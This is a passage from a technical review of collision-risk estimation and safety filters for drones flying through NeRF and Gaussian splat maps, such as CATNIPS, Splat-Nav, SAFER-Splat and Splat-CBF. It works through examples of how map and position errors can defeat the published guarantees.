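The drone flights are the only test against real obstacles. The team flew 10 precomputed paths in the Flightroom, most of them about 20 seconds long, and two more in which the planner updated the path during the flight. None of the 12 flights ended in a collision. In one flight, the calculated distance to an obstacle came close to zero, which the team attributes to using a box larger than the drone in the calculation. They confirmed by eye that the drone had touched nothing. By the formula for repeated trials, 12 successes out of 12 support a success rate of at least 77.9% at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the flights were independent, although the last two reused earlier start and goal points.

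### When the map is confidently wrong

Chen and colleagues say they aim to quantify collision risk accurately "regardless of the quality of the trained NeRF". They reason that a poor map will give a high collision probability where a good map of the same place would give a low one. That is plausible when a lack of photographs leaves a haze around an obstacle, because the haze raises Λ over a wider area and the planner keeps the robot farther away.

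But a poor map can also be sharp and wrong. If the map leaves out a glass door, Λ will be close to zero there, so the formula will give a probability of safety close to 100%. The experiments don't support the broader claim either, because they varied the thresholds, allowances and grids but not the quality of the photographs. In *Splat-Nav*, a later paper from the lab, Chen and colleagues compared points extracted from a NeRF of Stonehenge with the true surface and found relatively poor geometry "despite having good photometric quality", especially before they removed stray points.

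CATNIPS computes the collision probability for one trained network and ignores the uncertainty over that network's parameters. Many different networks could fit the same photographs about equally well but differ in places the photographs barely cover. Suppose that nine of ten equally plausible networks give a position a 0.1% chance of collision, and the tenth, which has an obstacle there, gives it 99%. The chance of collision is then about 10%, but an engineer who trained just one network would most likely get 0.1%.

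Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They contrast their work with Bayes' Rays, a method by Goli and colleagues that estimates uncertainty over the parameters, and hope future work will combine the two. A combination would help where the photographs don't fully determine the geometry, but it could still miss the glass door, as an ensemble could.

CATNIPS also argues that an accurate account of uncertainty "must admit for some probability of collision". To rule out collisions entirely, a NeRF would need a density of exactly zero outside every obstacle and infinity inside, which a continuous network can't represent. The paper adds that perception errors always leave some chance that the map is wrong about what is solid. This is a good argument against promising zero risk. However, the CATNIPS probability includes perception errors only when they show up in the density, so these errors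 can also make that probability too low.

Other researchers have since computed collision probabilities for Gaussian splat maps. According to *CollisionSplatting* (2026), the SPLANNING method represents the robot as spheres and rigorously bounds the probability that it collides with the map. The bound still does not account for errors in the map itself.

### Error in the drone's own position

CATNIPS treats the drone's position as exact. The formula for Λ integrates the density over the body at a given position and orientation, and does not account for the chance that the drone is somewhere else. The PURR covers every position within one cube, but it does not protect the drone if the estimated position is in a free cube and the true position is in the unsafe cube next to it. Chen and colleagues observe that earlier work on chance constraints usually treated the robot's state as uncertain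 and the map as known. They also show how the particle model could help a robot estimate its position from depth measurements, but they do not include the remaining error in the collision probability.

NeRF-Nav had the same gap. Its position filter produced a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, but its planner used only the estimate. Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote that they were still working on using the uncertainty to reduce collision risk.

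An engineer could partly account for error in the position estimate by enlarging the drone in the calculation. Suppose the true position is within 5 centimetres of the estimate 99% of the time. Adding 5 centimetres to the radius of the sphere and keeping the 95% threshold would limit the chance of exceeding the allowed overlap at any one position to at most 6%: 5% from the map and 1% from the position estimate. The larger sphere would rule out some narrow passages, and the engineer would still need evidence for the 99% figure. That evidence may be hard to get if the drone finds its position by comparing camera images with the same NeRF, because an error in the map could also shift the position estimate.

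## Control barrier functions on Gaussian splat maps

A planner can treat every ellipsoid in a Gaussian splat map as a solid obstacle and check for collisions geometrically, without computing a probability. *Splat-Nav* (Chen and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) first searches a coarse grid for a rough route. Along each stretch of the route, it places flat planes between the drone and the nearby ellipsoids. The planes enclose a corridor free of ellipsoids, and *Splat-Nav* fits Bézier curves inside it, much as CATNIPS does. It can replan more than twice a second.

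Splat-Nav also estimates the drone's position from its camera. It starts from a rough guess, uses the map to draw the view from there, and matches distinctive points between the drawn image and the camera image. The map supplies the distance to each point, and Splat-Nav solves for the position and angle that best line up the two images. In flight, the average position error was about 4 centimetres for three of the four goals and 8 centimetres for the fourth.

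The collision test ignores this error unless an engineer enlarges the drone's ellipsoid by hand. For the flights, the team modelled a drone 37 centimetres across as a sphere 50 centimetres across, which leaves nearly 7 centimetres on each side. The drone collided in one of 120 flights, on the way to the goal with the 8-centimetre average. It had been facing the edge of the scene, where a shortage of training photographs made the map poor and probably caused the position estimate to fail as well.

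### A filter between the pilot and the motors

Unlike Splat-Nav, which plans whole paths, SAFER-Splat (2024, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025) is a safety filter. It passes on each command from a pilot or planner, changing it only when it would be unsafe. It can use a map that the drone is still building.

The filter treats the robot as a sphere of radius r and finds the point on each ellipsoid nearest to the robot's centre. No simple formula gives this point, but Chen and colleagues reduce the problem to an equation in one unknown with exactly one solution. A graphics processor solves it for all the ellipsoids in parallel by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the solution. If d is the distance from the robot's centre to the nearest point, the control barrier function outside the ellipsoid is

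h = d² − (r + ε)²,

where ε is a buffer that the engineer chooses. The function is positive when the gap between robot and ellipsoid is wider than ε, and zero when it equals ε.

The filter controls acceleration, which changes the robot's velocity at once but its position only later. The safety condition therefore involves the second derivative of h:

ḧ + (α + β)ḣ + αβh ≥ 0.

The gains α and β are positive constants that set how early and how firmly the filter intervenes. Each ellipsoid gives one such inequality, which is linear in the commanded acceleration. The filter then solves a quadratic program to find the acceleration closest to the pilot's command that satisfies all the inequalities. Most of the inequalities are redundant, and the software discards about 99.9% of the ellipsoids before solving.

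### What the theorem needs

The theorem in the SAFER-Splat paper applies to a double integrator, a robot that produces any commanded acceleration instantly. According to the theorem, if h starts at or above zero for every ellipsoid, the quadratic program always has a solution and the robot therefore stays safe.

A solution exists because the robot can brake in proportion to its velocity v, with acceleration −(α + β)v. This cancels the ḣ term in every inequality, and the remaining terms cannot be negative outside an ellipsoid. The same braking command therefore satisfies all the inequalities, even in a map with half a million ellipsoids.

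The robot is guaranteed to stay safe only if it starts in a safe position and slowly enough, but the theorem as published requires only the safe position. Let g = ḣ + αh. The safety condition is then ġ + βg ≥ 0, so if g starts at zero or above, it cannot become negative, and neither can h. If g starts below zero, the condition allows h to become negative.

Take a robot 1 metre from a flat surface and approaching it at 1 metre per second, with r + ε = 0.5 metres and both gains equal to 1. Then h = 0.75 and ḣ = −2. If a is the acceleration away from the surface, ḧ = 2 + 2a, and the condition becomes

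2 + 2a − 4 + 0.75 ≥ 0, so a ≥ 0.625 m/s².

Here g is −1.25. If the pilot keeps pushing forward, so that the filter supplies only the minimum acceleration, h equals (0.75 − 1.25t)e^(−t) after t seconds. Even with a perfect map, h reaches zero after 0.6 seconds, and a robot with a radius of 0.3 metres hits the surface after about 0.9 seconds. With these gains, the guarantee holds at a distance of 1 metre only if the robot approaches at 0.375 metres per second or less.

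A slower approach shows the effect of map error alone. At 0.3 metres per second, the filter requires at least 0.135 m/s², g is positive, and the robot's centre never comes within 0.5 metres of the mapped surface. Suppose r = 0.3 metres, ε = 0.2 metres, and the map puts the surface 0.3 metres too far back. After about 2.3 seconds, the centre is 0.6 metres from the mapped surface but only 0.3 metres from the real one, so the robot touches the real surface while h is still 0.11. The robot has obeyed the filter throughout, and according to the map it is still 10 centimetres from entering the buffer. A position error of 0.3 metres would have the same result.

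In this example the buffer covers map and position errors that add up to at most 0.2 metres. Chen and colleagues write that the engineer should choose ε and the size of the ellipsoids from "domain-specific knowledge", and they do not derive ε from a measured error. The size matters because each splat fades outward without a definite edge. The lab draws the edge at one standard deviation, whereas an ellipsoid containing 99% of the splat would be about 3.4 times as wide. In *Splat-Nav*, Chen and colleagues explain that the smaller ellipsoids closely match the depth images that the map produces. This checks the ellipsoids against the map's own output, and they leave calibration of the cutoff to future work.

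The theorem does not limit how hard the robot may have to brake. A corollary adds limits on speed and acceleration, which the braking command respects if the gains α and β add up to no more than the maximum acceleration divided by the maximum speed. For a drone limited to 2 m/s and 4 m/s², their sum can be at most 2. The corollary still assumes that the drone can accelerate instantly, although a real drone must tilt first.

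The theorem also assumes that the ellipsoids stay fixed. During a flight, the mapping software adds and moves them, and the filter reads the latest version before each calculation. Each update in effect restarts the filter, and nothing ensures that the robot is in a safe state when this happens. Suppose a surface first appears in the map when the robot is 0.6 metres away and moving at 1 metre per second. With both gains at 1, the filter requires only 0.24 m/s² of braking, but a robot with a radius of 0.3 metres needs 1.7 m/s² to stop in time. Higher gains would make the filter brake harder, but they can't prevent a collision if the surface appears too late.

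### Simulations and piloted flights

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 flights in each of five scenes, which contained between 15,000 and 500,000 ellipsoids. SAFER-Splat ran 20 to 50 times faster than NeRF-CBF, an earlier filter that checks safety by drawing depth images from a NeRF. NeRF-CBF failed completely in the Stonehenge scene and came much closer to obstacles than SAFER-Splat did in the others. SAFER-Splat also had occasional violations, which the team attributes to noise in the simulated motion. They measured all distances to a high-resolution splat map, so the simulations provide little evidence about errors in the map itself.

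The drone tests did involve real obstacles. A pilot flew a 22-centimetre drone in three environments and repeatedly tried to crash it, but never caused a collision. The drone estimated its own position from its camera and motion sensors, and sent images and depth measurements over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer. The computer trained a map of 150,000 to 300,000 ellipsoids during the flight and returned filtered commands 15 times a second. In two of the environments, h briefly fell below zero, by 1 to 4 millimetres according to the team, because the drone did not follow the filtered commands exactly.

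This is good evidence that the whole system can work, since the map, the position estimate and the motors were all real. It is weaker evidence for the abstract's statement that "a human pilot cannot invoke a collision". The team switched the filter on only after 5 to 30 seconds of flight, when the map already had some content, and three environments are too few to show how often a map leaves something out. The theorem also assumes continuous control, but a drone that flies at 1 metre per second and receives 15 commands per second travels about 7 centimetres between commands.

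The method assumes a relatively accurate map, but the team says this assumption does not hold in some situations, especially with moving objects. Errors in the estimated camera positions also make the map less accurate. The team hopes to account for uncertainty in the map and to extend the method beyond double-integrator robots.

### Faster filters and more realistic motors

Other groups soon used SAFER-Splat as the standard for comparison. Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2025), in *Perception-Integrated Safety Critical Control via Analytic Collision Cone Barrier Functions*, based the barrier on the robot's direction of motion instead of its distance from obstacles. For each ellipsoid, the velocities that would lead to a collision if the robot kept going straight form a cone, and the filter keeps the robot's velocity outside it. Because the barrier depends directly on velocity, it needs only a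 first derivative, and it acts while the robot is still far from the obstacle.

In 50 simulated flights through one scene, their collision-cone filter took a third of SAFER-Splat's planning time and gave smoother paths, with almost the same success rate. The paths were also shorter, partly because some runs ended early when the filter's optimization problem had no solution. SAFER-Splat did better when the robot started very close to an obstacle, because the collision-cone filter could not turn the robot out of the cone in time.

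The same group then dealt with motor limits in *FastBridge* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2026). They prove that the barrier's real rate of change differs from the calculated rate by a term proportional to the error in acceleration. If that term is negative enough, a drone can leave the safe set even though every command satisfied the barrier condition. Their new filter models the drone's full motion and the limits of its rotors. It also simulates a backup manoeuvre that the drone can use if the quadratic program has no solution. They tested the backup version on a real drone. The new model is much closer to a real aircraft than the double integrator, but safety is still defined as staying outside the ellipsoids in the map.

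In *PolyMerge*, Hong, Chiu and colleagues (2026) made the map small enough for a tiny drone's own processor. Their software marks every small cube that touches an ellipsoid, wraps groups of cubes in convex shapes with flat sides, and merges neighbouring shapes until few enough remain. They prove that the shapes cover every ellipsoid. In simulation, the filter ran about 100 times faster than SAFER-Splat. On board a Crazyflie drone, it ran 125 times a second with 150 shapes and 500 times a second with 10. The drone flew through a hoop with 150 shapes, but had to go around it with 10 because the shapes filled the hoop.

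The proof assumes the splat map is accurate. In the experiments, the drone got its position from a motion-capture system, which Hong and colleagues assumed was exact. Before the flights, they deleted cubes that touched fewer than 30 ellipsoids, to remove specks that splat maps often contain in empty air. This could also delete a thin real object, and the guarantee covers only what remains in the map.

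### Does "risk-aware" include map error?

Some newer barriers are meant to account for uncertainty in the map. Khass, Cosse and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields*, treat the distance to each splat as random, with a spread set by the splat's size. They replace the distance with its average over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%, and combine all the splats into one smooth barrier, so the quadratic program has a single safety constraint.

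For a normal distribution, the worst 10% of values average 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst 30% average 1.16. If the spread is the splat's longest half-axis, as in the group's later work, the method is equivalent to surrounding each splat with a sphere whose radius is 1.75 or 1.16 times that half-axis. This adds caution but doesn't measure map error. As Tscholl and colleagues point out, a splat's covariance describes its shape, unlike an ordinary covariance. A large splat on a well-photographed wall therefore gets a wide margin, while a small splat in the wrong place gets a narrow one and a glass door missing from the map gets none.

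*SemSafe-3DGS* (2026) claims in its abstract to be safer than existing methods, but its comparison with SAFER-Splat does not show this. Average safety rates were 99.5% for SAFER-Splat and 98.75% and 99.25% for two settings of the risk-aware barrier. The risk-aware barrier was clearly faster, by a factor of 12 to 101 depending on the scene and setting.

Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026), in *Splat-CBF*, ran the broadest comparison, with 100 simulated runs in each of four scenes and the same robot model for every filter. The averages were:

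| Filter | Safe runs | Runs that got near the goal | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER-Splat | 99.5% | 88.5% | 63.8 ms |
| PolyMerge | 96.8% | 95.5% | 1.2 ms |
| Splat-CBF, worst 30% | 99.5% | 93.3% | 1.0 ms |
| Splat-CBF, worst 10% | 99.5% | 83.5% | 1.0 ms |

PolyMerge also needed about a minute beforehand to simplify each map. Its lower safety rate is surprising because the method covers every ellipsoid. One possible reason is that the filter was designed for a robot that changes velocity instantly, whereas these runs used a double integrator. The other filters did not differ in safety, so speed and reaching the goal are better reasons to choose among the filters.

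The full version of Splat-CBF also tries to improve the map by adding a second constraint that turns the camera toward poorly known splats near the planned path. The filter relaxes this constraint whenever it conflicts with safety. In one simulated environment, the robot reached its goal in 74 seconds, compared with 103 seconds when it did not steer its camera. A wheeled robot also completed a 28-metre indoor route with its calculated safety margin above zero throughout. Steering the camera addresses map error more directly than widening the margin does, but the software scores a view by what it would reveal about splats already in the map, so a glass door with no splats adds nothing to the score.

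Schwager's lab also developed COVER, a method for choosing camera views, in *Coverage Optimization for Camera View Selection* (2026). Khass and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm in front of a shelf, and it gave the best maps of the three view-selection methods they tried. The root-mean-square depth error was still 36 centimetres after at most nine new images. A few large errors may account for much of that figure, but a 20-centimetre buffer would not cover a 36-centimetre error.

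### Margins based on measured error

A measurement-robust control barrier function accounts for state-estimation error in its safety condition. Dean, Taylor and colleagues introduced the idea in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020). The engineer supplies a bound on how far the estimated state can be from the true one. The filter tightens the safety condition by an amount that grows with the bound and with the size of the command. If the bound always holds, the true state stays safe.

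Proving the bound is the hard part. For a position estimate from a camera, the proof requires training data close to every situation the robot will meet, and an assumption about how quickly the error can change between situations. A bound on position error also does not account for obstacles missing from the map. Hong and colleagues note that other work on safe control from images likewise concentrates on position error and assumes simple obstacles of known shape.

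*Perceive With Confidence* (2024), by Dixit, Mei and colleagues, uses conformal prediction to decide how much to enlarge the obstacles that a trained model detects, to account for detection errors. The calculation is the same as for the ensemble's alarm threshold, but with whole rooms in place of single images. For each of 99 rooms with known obstacles, engineers find the smallest enlargement that would have covered the obstacles from every position the robot might take. The 95th smallest of these values has at least a 95% probability of being enough for a new room from the same source. Because each value accounts for every position in a room, the result still holds when the robot's movements change what its camera sees.

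Unlike a hand-set ε, this method would count a missed glass door as an error. If the model missed such doors in more than a few of the 99 rooms, the required enlargement would be so large that the robot could hardly move. But the method assumes that the new room comes from the same source as the others and that nothing in it moves. It also requires accurate measurements of obstacles in many rooms.
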